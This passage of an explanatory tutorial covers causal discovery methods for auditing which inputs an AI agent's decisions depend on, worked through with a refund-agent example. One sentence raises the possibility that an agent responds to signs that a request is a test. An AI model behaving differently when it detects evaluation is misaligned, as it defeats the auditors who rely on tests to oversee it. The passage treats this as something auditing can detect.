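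The other tests with one conditioning variable all find a dependence, which leaves the links F–T, F–A and V–A. The algorithm then stops, because no variable has enough neighbours left to form a conditioning set of two. It has run about a dozen tests, compared with the 24 needed to test every pair given every possible conditioning set.

To find directions, the algorithm looks for two unlinked variables with a shared neighbour. F and V share the neighbour A, and they were independent when A was not held fixed. If A caused both of them, or lay on a chain between them, they would have been dependent, so both arrows must point into A. T and A share the neighbour F, but F is in their separating set, so the arrows do not converge on F. Finally, if pointing a remaining link one way would create a cycle or a new pair of converging arrows, the algorithm points it the other way. This step leaves F–T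 undirected, so the auditor cannot tell from the logs whether faults make customers angry or angry customers report more faults. But the auditor only needs the parents of A, which the algorithm has correctly identified as F and V.

With limited data, some tests give the wrong answer, and one early mistake can cause others because deleting a link changes which conditioning sets the algorithm tries next. The result can then depend on the order of the columns in the data. Colombo and Maathuis tested an extreme case, the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in just 63 samples, and ran the algorithm with the columns in 25 random orders. Each run found roughly 5,000 links, but only about 1,500 appeared in every run. Their modified version, PC-stable, is a better choice for an auditor because it updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of one size, so column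 order no longer affects which links survive.

### Using the order of events

The algorithm could direct the arrows into A only because the logs included V. If the logs held only F, T and A, the algorithm would still find the links T–F–A but could not direct either of them. The tests could not then rule out that approving a refund causes the fault report.

The order of events rules out any arrow from the decision back to an input, as in the maze. If there are also no hidden common causes, every variable still linked to the action is a parent. (A later section covers the FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes.)

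Knowing the time order of the variables also prevents mistakes. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, sort variables into tiers by time and never condition on later variables when testing whether earlier ones are independent. In their simulations with 20 variables and 1,000 records, PC with tiers found more of the true links than PC without them, with little or no increase in the share of false ones. It runs fewer tests, so it has fewer chances to delete a real link. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) shows that the restriction remains valid when some variables are hidden. For an agent that acts repeatedly, each message or observation can have its own tier.

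An auditor who wants only the action's parents can skip the tests between inputs. By the Markov condition, it is enough to test each input against the action, conditioning on subsets of the other inputs still linked to the action. For the refund agent, these tests remove T, which is independent of the action given F, and keep F and V.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses an even simpler rule, in which an input is a parent of an output if the two are dependent given all the other inputs. Any indirect path from an input to the output must reach the output through another input, and holding that other input fixed blocks the path, so each input-output pair needs only one test. When every combination of inputs occurs, as in the refund agent's logs, the rule directly tests the definition of direct dependence. It fails in the normal maze because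 the floor never varies once the pill's location is fixed.

Other kinds of prior knowledge can cause trouble. Suppose the auditor tells the software that the agent can't respond to tone. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, found that the popular packages pcalg and causal-learn delete the forbidden link at the start and treat the pair as independent without any conditioning. In T–F–A, both arrows would then point to F, wrongly making the approval a cause of the fault report. Their version still looks for a separating set. Bang and colleagues' method would also avoid this error, since it does not allow an arrow from a later tier to an earlier one.

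### An application in reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues applied their rule to the environments of reinforcement-learning agents. The inputs are the current state and the agent's action, and the outputs are the next state and outcomes such as a crash. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they used seven state variables, two engine controls and three outcomes. With nine inputs and ten outputs, the rule requires 90 tests. PC would start by testing all 171 pairs of the 19 variables and then retest many of them with different conditioning sets. This reduction depends on the assumption that outputs do not affect one another within a step.

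The researchers collected 150,000 samples from a trained agent, adding noise to its actions. They found no causal parents for one outcome, whether the lander had come to rest, and attributed this to the policy giving too few chances to observe its causes. They also concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the agent, but a lack of data doesn't support that conclusion. In a task based on the game StarCraft II, they found no arrow from the number of workers to later income, although more workers do bring in more money. The agent had explored building workers too little to reveal the connection.

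Their graph describes the environment. Its arrows show what actions do, but not what the agent bases its actions on. Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the arrows are the same whatever policy generated the data. Agents A and B from the grass-sand experiment would therefore have the same graph, although they follow different cues. One could audit the lander's policy by applying the same rule a step earlier, with the seven state variables as inputs and the two engine controls as outputs, which would take 14 tests.

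### Choosing a test

For discrete variables, the usual choice is a chi-square test. Suppose the refund logs hold 1,000 requests, half of them angry, and the agent approved 290 angry and 110 calm ones. If tone and approval were independent, we would expect 200 approvals in each group. The test squares each difference between an observed and an expected count, divides by the expected count and adds up the results, including those for refusals. The total is 135, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence at the 5% level. To condition on F, the auditor calculates separate totals for requests with and without a fault and adds them.

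For continuous variables, software often uses Fisher's z test, which checks whether two variables remain correlated after subtracting the linear effect of the others. It can go wrong when relationships are curved or when the amount of noise varies. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a more flexible test. The auditor uses any regression method to predict X from the conditioning variables Z, and Y from Z. For each record, R is the product of the two prediction errors:

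R = (X − predicted X) × (Y − predicted Y)

G = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If X and Y are independent given Z, the errors are uncorrelated and G is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is evidence of dependence at the 5% level. The regressions must be accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which still allows each error to shrink fairly slowly.

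This test can miss effects that average out, as in the earlier example where an angry tone has opposite effects on requests with and without a fault. The auditor can reveal that effect by also testing the product of T and F. Kernel tests can detect more general forms of dependence, but they can also give false positives. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces false positives in a popular kernel test largely to errors in estimating how a variable depends on Z.

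When testing text, the auditor usually has to work with labels or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an incomplete representation of the text under test mainly makes real dependences harder to detect. But if the representation of the conditioning text leaves out something relevant, the test can find false dependences, as it would with an omitted variable. The researchers also tested whether language models' summaries of German parliamentary speeches contained information about the speaker's party group or gender beyond the speech itself. They found that the summaries did, for two models and every combination of representations they tried.

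Labelling errors can make the refund agent appear to use tone when it doesn't. Suppose a classifier labels whether each request reports a fault, and gets 10% of requests wrong regardless of tone. Among requests labelled as faults, the agent approves 68% of the angry ones and 52% of the calm ones, because the angry ones are more likely to report a real fault. More data would only make the test more likely to wrongly indicate that the agent uses tone. The auditor should therefore check a sample of labels by hand before conditioning on them, and treat a small remaining dependence on a related variable with suspicion.

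### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that the difficulty with continuous variables is fundamental. Suppose a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then, at any sample size, it also detects a dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

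The proof works by encoding one variable inside another. If an agent responds to tone as well as price, and the logs record the price to many decimal places, we can construct a second dataset in which the twelfth decimal place of the price encodes the tone. The exact price then determines the tone, so the decision is independent of tone given price. But the values in the two datasets are almost identical, so a test that often detects the conditional dependence in the first will often wrongly report one in the second.

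The theorem applies only when Z is continuous. If Z has only a few values, the auditor can test within each value, as with F. Grouping prices into bands makes Z discrete but does not solve the problem, because prices still vary within a band and can affect both the variable under test and the decision.

With continuous conditioning variables, the auditor has to assume something about the data. For Shah and Peters's test, it is that the regressions can predict both variables from Z accurately enough with the available records. The auditor can partly check this by measuring prediction errors on records that the regressions did not use. If a policy changes sharply at a cut-off, such as €500, the auditor needs a regression method that can represent jumps, such as decision trees. He et al. think that hidden dependence of the kind used in the proof does not explain why popular tests often fail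 in practice, so an auditor should worry more about ordinary estimation errors than about such hidden dependence.

### Conditioning sets, thresholds and repeated tests

Conditioning on many variables leaves few records for each combination of their values. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records leave about ten for each. A test may then miss a dependence and lead PC to delete a true link, which Averin and colleagues point out can also make the directions of other links wrong. This is the main argument for PC's small sets over a single test that conditions on everything. An auditor can also cap the sets at, say, three variables. The cap may leave false links between pairs that only a larger set would separate, but it doesn't cause PC to delete true ones.

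The significance level α is the rate of false positives that the auditor accepts in each test. Lower values tend to give fewer links. Because PC reuses α across many tests that depend on one another's results, Colombo and Maathuis treat it as a tuning parameter, not as an error rate for the whole graph. PC keeps a link only if every test finds dependence, so each additional conditioning set is another chance to delete a real parent by mistake.

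Error rates are easier to control with one test per input. If the agent ignores 20 candidate variables, testing each at the 5% level will, on average, falsely identify one as a parent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. At 0.25% per test, the chance of reporting any false parent is at most 5%, but the auditor will miss more real ones. If the auditor can run follow-up experiments, a more lenient level is usually better at this stage, because an experiment can eliminate a false candidate, but the auditor may never re-examine a variable that the algorithm deleted.

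These calculations assume independent records. Successive steps of one run are not independent, so 100 runs of 1,000 steps contain less information than 100,000 separate runs. Taking one decision from each run avoids this problem but discards data. In very large logs, the auditor should also check the size of each effect, since even trivial differences will be statistically significant.

The auditor should choose the threshold in advance and report how the list of parents changes at other values. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that a language model assisting with the analysis should not adjust thresholds or supply arrows. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an arrow came from the data or from the model's training text.

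### Randomising an input

Experiments can remove the need for conditioning. If the auditor sets the tone of each request by coin flip, tone is unrelated to faults, order value and everything else that preceded the flip, whether or not it was recorded. The auditor can then compare the approval rates of angry and calm requests. For the refund agent, both rates are 40%.

A difference between the groups proves an effect only if the intervention is clean in the sense defined earlier. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) adds the condition that nobody may select records according to the results. An auditor could break this condition by discarding the trials in which the agent asked for more information.

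Randomising also avoids Shah and Peters's theorem, because the auditor knows the probability of each tone given everything else. If tone has no effect, replacing the real coin flips with new ones should not systematically change the result. The auditor can redraw the tones 999 times, leaving the decisions as they were, and recalculate the difference between tones each time. If 20 of the redraws give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021. The p-value is valid for any sample size and any measure of difference. The auditor can add the size of the difference in cases with a fault to the size of the difference in cases without one, which would catch opposite effects that cancel in the overall average.

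### Combining logs and experiments

The auditor can often randomise only some inputs and has logs for the rest. Mooij and colleagues' method, joint causal inference, pools all the records and adds a context variable, C, that marks which experiment each record came from. A standard discovery algorithm then treats C as one more variable, with the constraint that nothing in the system affects it.

Suppose the auditor adds an experiment in which every order is expensive. Approval is 40% in the logs and 30% in the experiment, so C and A are dependent. But among expensive orders, approval is 30% in both the logs and the experiment, so C is independent of A given V. The algorithm therefore deletes the link C–A, leaving a graph in which the experiment affects the decision only through order value.

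This can also expose a hidden common cause. Suppose the logs lack F, and the auditor makes every message angry in a second experiment. Overall approval stays at 40%, so C and A are independent. But among angry messages, approval is 58% in the logs and 40% in the experiment, so C and A are dependent given T. This pattern means that T has one arrow from C and another from either A or a common cause of A and T. The decision can't affect the tone of an earlier message, so something unrecorded must affect both.

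Invariant causal prediction is a related approach that looks for relationships that stay the same across contexts. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that the distribution of an effect given its causes should be the same in every context, unless something intervened on the effect itself. The method tests every subset of the candidate variables for this property and reports the variables that appear in every subset that passes. With the logs and the expensive-order experiment, {V} passes, so the method reports only V. If we add records from a product recall, during which 80% of requests report a fault, {V} no longer passes because approval of cheap orders rises from 50% to 74%. Only {F, V} and {F, V, T} pass, so the method reports F and V. The method can miss parents when the contexts don't vary enough, but it is unlikely to report false ones if its assumptions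 hold.

The context variable stands for every difference between the experiments, including differences the auditor didn't intend. Mooij and colleagues imagine a trial in which plants chosen by coin flip get sugar dissolved in water and the rest get nothing. An analyst who records only the sugar will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, even if the water was the cause. Similarly, if the auditor sends all the edited requests from a new test account, the agent may be responding to the account rather than the edits. Sending unedited requests from the same account would separate the two effects.

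If C is still associated with the decision given every recorded input, either the policy changed between the contexts, perhaps because the shop updated the agent, or the agent is responding to something unrecorded that differs between them. The unrecorded difference could include signs that a request is a test.

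## Finding dependences by scoring candidate graphs

The PC algorithm can delete a real parent if a single independence test gives the wrong result. Score-based discovery instead compares whole models. For the refund agent, the auditor can score each possible set of parents by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and keep the set with the highest score.

### The Bayesian information criterion

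The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, write it as

score = log L − (k/2) × ln n

Here n is the number of records and k is the number of parameters in the model. L, the likelihood, is the probability that the model gives to the recorded data when its parameters fit those data as well as possible. Higher scores are better. (Many textbooks multiply the formula by −2, which makes lower scores better.)

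To predict approvals, a model needs one probability for each combination of the parents' values. That makes two probabilities for {F}, four for {F, V} and eight for {F, V, T}. If the approval probability in some group of requests is p, each record in the group adds p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood on average. This is −0.3251 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, −0.6109 when p is 0.7, and −0.6931 when p is 0.5. With 1,000 records, half of which report a fault, the expected log-likelihoods are

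{F}: 500 × (−0.6109) + 500 × (−0.3251) = −468.0

{F, V}: 250 × (−0.3251) + 250 × (−0.6931) + 500 × (−0.3251) = −417.1

Adding V therefore gains about 51. It also adds two parameters, each with a penalty of ½ × ln 1,000 = 3.45, for a total of about 7. Including V therefore improves the score by about 44.

Tone (T) adds nothing to the expected log-likelihood once the model includes F and V. But a useless parameter still raises the fitted log-likelihood by about 0.5 on average, because the model can adjust it to match noise. Adding T to {F, V} adds four parameters, which raise the fitted log-likelihood by about 2 on average, while the score subtracts a penalty of about 14 for them. The probability that noise alone raises the fitted log-likelihood by more than 14 is about 15 in a million.

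The table gives the expected scores for all eight parent sets, leaving out the small chance gains.

| Parents of the decision | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −673 | 3 | −676 |
| V | 2 | −652 | 7 | −659 |
| T | 2 | −604 | 7 | −611 |
| V, T | 4 | −574 | 14 | −588 |
| F, T | 4 | −468 | 14 | −482 |
| F | 2 | −468 | 7 | −475 |
| F, V, T | 8 | −417 | 28 | −445 |
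| F, V | 4 | −417 | 14 | −431 |

The true set leads by 14 points. By convention, a lead of more than 5 points on this scale counts as very strong evidence, so an auditor should report every set within about 5 points of the best.

BIC scores a dependence by how much it improves the fit on average over the logged requests, so it can miss a strong dependence that affects few of them. At the shop where only 5% of requests report a fault, V affects about 50 of the 1,000 decisions. Adding V improves the fit by about 5, but the penalty is 7, so BIC will often leave it out. With 10,000 records, the improvement would be 51, well above the penalty of 9.

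The formula also assumes that the records are independent. Suppose an agent's steps are so repetitive that each decision appears ten times in the log. The chance gain from adding T rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, but the penalty rises only from 14 to 18 because it grows with the logarithm of n. BIC would then often add a variable that the agent ignores. Taking one decision from each run, as with independence tests, avoids this.

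### Scoring records from experiments

To score logs and experiments together, the auditor needs a likelihood that covers both. The refund agent's graph splits the probability of a logged record into one factor per variable:

P(f, v, t, a) = P(f) × P(v) × P(t | f) × P(a | f, v)

If the auditor sets the tone by coin flip, its probability is ½ whether or not the customer reports a fault, so ½ replaces P(t | f). The other factors stay as they were. The ½ is the same for every candidate graph and cannot affect the comparison, so the auditor can drop it. In general,

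log L = the sum, over all records and over the variables that nobody set in that record, of ln P(variable | its parents)

*Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (Cooper and Yoo, 1999) applies this rule to discrete variables by counting. A record counts towards a variable's probabilities only if nobody set that variable, whether or not anyone set its parents. In the paper's example, the experimenter sets the second of two variables in four of 11 cases, so only the other seven count towards that variable's probabilities. For the refund agent, an expensive order with a fault counts the same whether a customer or the auditor placed it.

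The auditor therefore learns nothing about the action's parents by forcing the action. If the auditor makes the agent approve a request, the score for that record has no term for A. The record may help show what approvals lead to, but not why the agent makes them. The same applies to decisions that a human supervisor overrode. If the auditor treats these as the agent's own, and the supervisor usually gave in to angry customers, tone will seem to influence the agent.

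Randomising the inputs, by contrast, keeps the term for A and makes it more informative. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the agent follows the fault report or the tone. {F} and {T} each have two parameters, so their penalties are equal and their scores differ only in log-likelihood. The table shows the expected gap for 1,000 records as F and T agree more often.

| How often F and T agree | Lead of {F} over {T} |
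|---|---|
| 50% (tone set by coin flip) | 205 |
| 80% (the refund logs) | 136 |
| 90% | 79 |
| 95% | 42 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Almost all the evidence comes from requests where the two differ. At 99% agreement, only about ten requests in 1,000 do. A sample of 100 records at this rate has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case {F} and {T} get identical scores. In the normal maze, where agreement is 100%, the scores are identical however many records there are.

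Adding 100 experimental requests with a random tone to 1,000 logged ones at 99% agreement raises the expected lead of {F} from 9 to about 50. This is more than the two datasets would give separately, because a model with T as the only parent has to use the same approval probabilities for both, and no single set of probabilities fits both well.

An intervention sometimes fails to set a variable to its intended value. Cooper and Yoo mention trial patients who decide not to take the drug assigned to them. Similarly, when an auditor uses a program to rewrite a message as angry, the result may not be angry. Cooper and Yoo suggest recording the intended value as a separate variable that influences the actual one, and then treating all the data as observational.

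### Greedy search

When the order of the variables is unknown, the number of possible graphs grows too fast with the number of variables to score them all. Four variables have 543 possible graphs without cycles, and ten have about 4 × 10¹⁸. However, BIC is a sum of separate scores, one for each variable given its parents, so adding an arrow changes only the score of the variable it points to.

Greedy equivalence search, or GES, uses this to build a graph. It starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, and then removes arrows as long as doing so raises the score. It moves between equivalence classes instead of individual graphs. On the refund logs, it first links F and A, which raises the score by 202 after the penalty, and then F and T, which raises it by 189. Adding V as a second parent of A raises it by another 44 and fixes the direction of both arrows into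 A. The link between F and T stays undirected, as it did with PC.

Hauser and Bühlmann's greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES) extends greedy equivalence search to experimental data. The auditor supplies the data and lists which variables were set in each record. The algorithm scores graphs using the interventional likelihood and searches smaller classes of graphs, whose members would look the same even in those experiments. It adds a third phase that reverses arrows, and it repeats all three phases until none raises the score.

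*Causal Structure Learning* (2017) explains that GES finds the right class given unlimited data if there are no cycles or hidden common causes and faithfulness holds. GIES has no such guarantee. *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (Wang, Solus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with seven variables, and experiments on two of them, in which GIES can reach a wrong graph and has an even chance of getting stuck there, however much data it has. The failure comes from the search, because *Jointly interventional and observational data* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2013) proves that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the class with the best BIC is the right one given enough data and faithfulness.

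With limited data, GES also tends to add too many links. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 records from a system of four variables. In 31% of the datasets, the best-scoring step at one stage of the search added an arrow between two variables with no direct link. Their version does not link a pair if it finds that an arrow between them would lower the score of some graph in the current class. It can first learn a class from the logs and then use experiments to find the link directions that are still unknown, and they prove that this gives the right answer with unlimited data. However, using experiments only for directions wastes information, because they can also help to find the links. Hauser and Bühlmann raise this objection against an earlier two-stage method. An auditor with few logs and many experiments should score both together.

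### Continuous and exact search

Other methods replace the step-by-step search with continuous optimisation, as in training a neural network. The difficulty is ruling out cycles. NOTEARS, an influential example, allows cycles during the search and penalises them. Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, avoid them from the start by searching over orderings of the variables. Each variable i has a number θᵢ, and variables with higher numbers tend to come earlier. Each possible arrow also has its own probability pᵢⱼ, and it can appear only if it runs from an earlier variable to a later one. So

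P(arrow from i to j) = pᵢⱼ × exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

PACER draws graphs from this distribution, scores them by the interventional likelihood minus a penalty on the expected number of arrows, and adjusts the distribution to make graphs with above-average scores more likely. For linear models with Gaussian noise, an exact formula replaces the random draws. The method can handle thousands of variables and can use neural networks to model how each variable depends on its parents. It still assumes no hidden common causes and that interventions fully override a variable's usual causes. Viñas Torné and colleagues warn that it does not provide calibrated uncertainty, so an auditor shouldn't read an arrow probability of 0.9 as 90% confidence.

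Integer programming can show that no better graph exists, which greedy and continuous search cannot. The program first scores every possible parent set for every variable, and a solver then chooses one set per variable to maximise the total score. Choosing the best set for each variable separately might create a cycle, so the solver also gives each variable a position and requires every arrow to run from a lower position to a higher one. If the solver finishes, its result is proven to be the best possible. If it runs out of time, it reports how far from the best the result could be.

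*Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026) extends this to experiments where nobody is sure which variables changed. For example, an auditor who rewrites messages to change their tone may also alter the fault report. For each parent set, the program tries every combination of experiments that might have overridden the variable and keeps the best. It certified the best solution in 126 of 180 runs with 10 to 30 variables, compared with 34 for a more direct formulation. But it typically took more than an hour on the larger, denser graphs, and it assumes linear relationships with Gaussian noise, which poorly suit a decision to approve or refuse.

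### When the action comes last

An auditor who wants only the action's parents rarely needs any of these searches. If the action comes after every candidate variable, no arrow can run from it to any of them, so no choice of its parents can create a cycle. The action's score is also a separate part of the total. The best graph therefore gives the action its best-scoring parent set, whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The auditor can find that set by ranking the possible sets, as in the table of eight. The ranking can use all records in which the agent itself chose the action, whether they come from logs or experiments.

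With 20 candidates there are about a million parent sets, but only 1,351 with three parents or fewer. The auditor can avoid fitting a separate model for each set by training one model with randomly masked inputs, as a later section explains. A neural network's parameter count is a poor measure of its complexity, so for neural networks the auditor should instead compare log-likelihoods on held-out records.

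The shortcut fails if a candidate variable was recorded after the action. Suppose the shop rates tone over the whole conversation, including the customer's reaction to a refusal. Because refusals make customers angry, tone helps to predict the decision, so the best parent set will include it. Sorting the variables into time tiers, as described earlier, prevents this.

Hidden common causes can also make graph scoring fail, even when the auditor has randomised the variable in question. Chen, Pan and Shen (2026), in *Proxy-Adjusted Causal Discovery from Targeted Interventions*, describe a randomised variable that affects a target only through an intermediate variable, while an unrecorded variable affects both the intermediate variable and the target. Holding the intermediate variable constant in the analysis can then make the target falsely appear to depend directly on the randomised variable.

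For example, suppose a different refund agent decides only on the customer's account history, which the logs leave out. Half of the customers have a good history, and the agent approves 90% of their requests and 30% of the rest. A fraud system flags every expensive order and every customer with a bad history, but the agent ignores the flag. The auditor sets each order's value to expensive or cheap by coin flip. Among flagged requests, the agent approves 60% of those for expensive orders and 30% of those for cheap ones, because a cheap order is flagged only if the customer has a bad history. With enough records, the best-scoring parent set is therefore order value and flag, neither of which the agent uses. Comparing all expensive orders with all cheap ones shows no dependence on order value, since the agent approves 60% of each. If the auditor can also set the flag, the false dependence disappears.

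### Scores compared with independence tests

Scoring graphs and testing for independence are almost the same for a few discrete variables in a known order. *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection* (Cowell, 2013) shows that, with complete data and a given order, certain independence tests are mathematically identical to comparing log-likelihood scores. Using BIC amounts to running a test whose significance level depends on the number of records. BIC includes a variable that adds two parameters, as V does, if the variable raises the log-likelihood by more than ln n. A variable with no effect would be included with probability of about 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 records.

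BIC therefore requires stronger evidence than a test at the usual 5% level. With only 50 refund records, BIC would add V to {F} a little over a third of the time, while a 5% test would detect V about half the time. An auditor who plans follow-up experiments may prefer the test when data are scarce, although PC loses part of this advantage by testing each pair repeatedly.

The approaches differ more when inputs are continuous. A score requires a model of how the decision depends on its parents, and a bad model can produce false parents. If the agent's behaviour changes sharply at €500 but the model allows only a gradual effect of price, anything that helps identify orders above €500, such as a courier used only for valuable parcels, will improve the score. Tests based on regression have a similar weakness, but an auditor can choose a test that assumes less about the form of the relationship.

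Scoring methods also differ from PC when two inputs always agree. In the normal maze, PC can delete both the floor and the pill, whereas scoring gives {floor} and {pill} the same score. This is more useful if the software reports the tie, but many programs return only one of the tied graphs, and the auditor would have no sign that the choice was arbitrary.

Running both methods is worthwhile when there are many candidates, continuous inputs or strong correlations. A variable that only one method selects is a good one to test by experiment. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same records, and an unrecorded account history would bias both in the same way.

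## Handling hidden common causes

If an auditor records everything an agent receives, the agent's inputs and its action can't have a hidden common cause, because only those inputs and chance can directly affect the action. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) accept this for image classifiers in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, since a classifier's output is a fixed function of the pixels. But an explanation in terms of pixels is rarely useful, so auditors describe images by features such as the shape of a bird's bill. They can't be sure that their list includes every relevant feature, and a missing one may affect the output while being related to features on the list.

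The refund agent has the same problem because it receives text, and F, V and T are only an auditor's summaries of that text. Suppose the logs leave out F, so the auditor can adjust only for order value. The agent approves 58% of angry messages and 22% of calm ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. The approval rates are 74% and 26% among cheap orders, and 42% and 18% among expensive ones. Those gaps, 48 and 24 points, average 36, so adjusting for order value leaves the overall gap unchanged.

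More logs would not help, because a second agent that ignored faults and approved requests at these four rates, based on tone and order value, would produce identical records. Setting each message's tone by coin flip distinguishes the two agents. The original agent then approves 40% of both angry and calm messages, while the second still shows the 36-point gap.

An agent's memory can also hide a common cause. Suppose the agent refuses a customer's first request and keeps a note of it. The refusal makes the customer's second message angry, and the note makes the agent more likely to refuse again. If the auditor looks only at second messages, anger will seem to cause refusals.

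### The FCI algorithm

The FCI algorithm (fast causal inference) is a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes. It begins by deleting links as PC does. The parents that would separate a pair may be missing from the data, so FCI then runs further tests with conditioning sets that can include more distant variables. Finally, it marks both ends of each remaining link. An arrowhead at a variable means that this variable does not affect the one at the other end. A plain end means that it does, and a circle means the algorithm could not determine which.

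An action cannot affect earlier inputs, so any link between an input X and the action A has an arrowhead at A. This leaves four possible results for each input.

| Result | Meaning | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| X → A | X affects the action | F, if the logs also record the product batch |
| X ○→ A | X affects the action, a hidden common cause affects both, or both | F and V in the original logs; T if F is missing |
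| X ↔ A | A hidden common cause affects both, and X does not affect the action | T, if F is missing but the logs record the time of day |
| No link | X and the action are independent given some set of the other variables | T in the original logs |

To see how FCI can rule out tone without F, suppose half of the messages arrive at night, when customers are angrier. At night, 90% of messages that report a fault and 30% of the others are angry, compared with 70% and 10% by day. The agent approves 40% of requests at both times. If tone affected its decisions, we would expect the approval rate to differ between night and day, because 60% of messages are angry at night and 40% by day.

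Among angry messages, however, the agent approves 55% at night and 62.5% by day, because anger at night is weaker evidence of a fault. So time of day and the decision become dependent only when the analysis conditions on tone. As with the context variable in joint causal inference, this pattern means two arrows converge on tone, one from a hidden common cause of tone and the decision. Here the auditor can detect that hidden cause without running an experiment.

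FCI needs a different pattern to establish that a variable is a cause. Suppose the complete logs also record each product's batch. Some batches have more faults, but once F is known, the batch gives no further information about the decision. If a hidden common cause linked faults to decisions, its arrow and the batch's arrow would both point to F, and conditioning on F would make the batch informative about the decision. It does not, so F must affect the decision, though the effect may still pass through variables the auditor did not record.

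FCI also handles the example in the previous section where the scoring method went wrong because of a hidden account history. Order value and the decision are independent overall, so FCI deletes their link. They become dependent given the fraud flag, so FCI marks the flag and the decision as sharing a hidden cause. Both results are right, since the agent uses neither order value nor the flag.

These conclusions still depend on faithfulness. If angry messages made approval more likely and something else about night-time messages made it less likely by the same amount, FCI would wrongly rule out tone as a cause. FCI is also often inconclusive. PC correctly identifies F and V as parents from the original refund logs by assuming that nothing is hidden, whereas FCI reports only that they may be causes.

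### A simulated test with a missing shape

Sani and colleagues tested FCI on classifiers, which make one prediction per image, but the same procedure would work for an agent's actions. Their simulated images can contain any combination of four shapes. For each image, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and a shape's name in the formulas equals 1 if the shape is present and 0 otherwise.

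P(horizontal bar) = U₁

P(vertical bar) = 1 − U₁

P(circle) = U₂

P(rectangle) = expit(0.75 × horizontal bar + 0.5 × circle)

P(label is 1) = expit(−0.5 + 2.5 × vertical bar + 1.75 × circle)

The function expit(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The label is 1 with probability 0.38 if an image has neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 0.78 with only a circle, 0.88 with only a vertical bar and 0.98 with both. The other two shapes don't affect the label.

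The researchers generated 5,000 images and trained a neural network to predict the label from the pixels. It was right for 81% of 2,000 test images, about as accurate as the randomness in the labels allows. They then ran FCI on the network's output and every shape except the circle, which made the circle a hidden common cause of the rectangle and the output. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and found that the rectangle only shares a hidden cause with the output. It could rule out the rectangle as a cause because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely but don't help predict the output once the vertical bar is known. The horizontal bar plays the same role as the time of day in the refund example.

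The result is fragile because two opposing effects on the output nearly cancel. An image with a rectangle is more likely to contain a circle, but it is also more likely to contain a horizontal bar and therefore less likely to contain a vertical one. If the network outputs 1 whenever an image contains a vertical bar, a circle or both, it does so for 76% of images with a rectangle and 73% of those without. With 5,000 images, a test at the 5% level would miss this difference about four times in ten. FCI would then delete the link that reveals the missing circle.

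The right answer in this simulation is also in some doubt, because the researchers knew which shapes determined the labels but could only presume that the network used the same ones. In a 2023 revision, Sani and colleagues replaced the simulation with a classifier whose inputs they controlled. They trained a network to detect each shape, then fed its detections into a simple logistic regression, whose coefficients showed that the output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. This time they hid the horizontal bar. FCI again marked the vertical bar as a possible cause, and it marked a third shape, a triangle, as only sharing a hidden cause with the output.

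### Results for birds and chest X-rays

The first real classifier sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy on test images. Each photograph was labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which Sani and colleagues merged into 26 broader ones, such as wing shape and back pattern. They resampled the data 50 times, ran FCI on each sample, and counted how often each attribute came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most often.

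In the 2023 revision, Sani and colleagues give a different list for the same dataset: size, eye colour and bill shape. The classifier's accuracy and the number of attributes are the same in both versions. The main difference they describe is that the significance level of the independence tests went from 0.05 to 0.00001. Both lists sound reasonable for telling birds apart, so we can't use plausibility to decide which is right.

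The second classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays and classified about 75% of 50 held-out images correctly. The analysis used 239 images, 120 with pneumonia and 119 without, and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resamples, the most stable causes or possible causes were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). These results are the same in both versions. The researchers found the results reassuring because all three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

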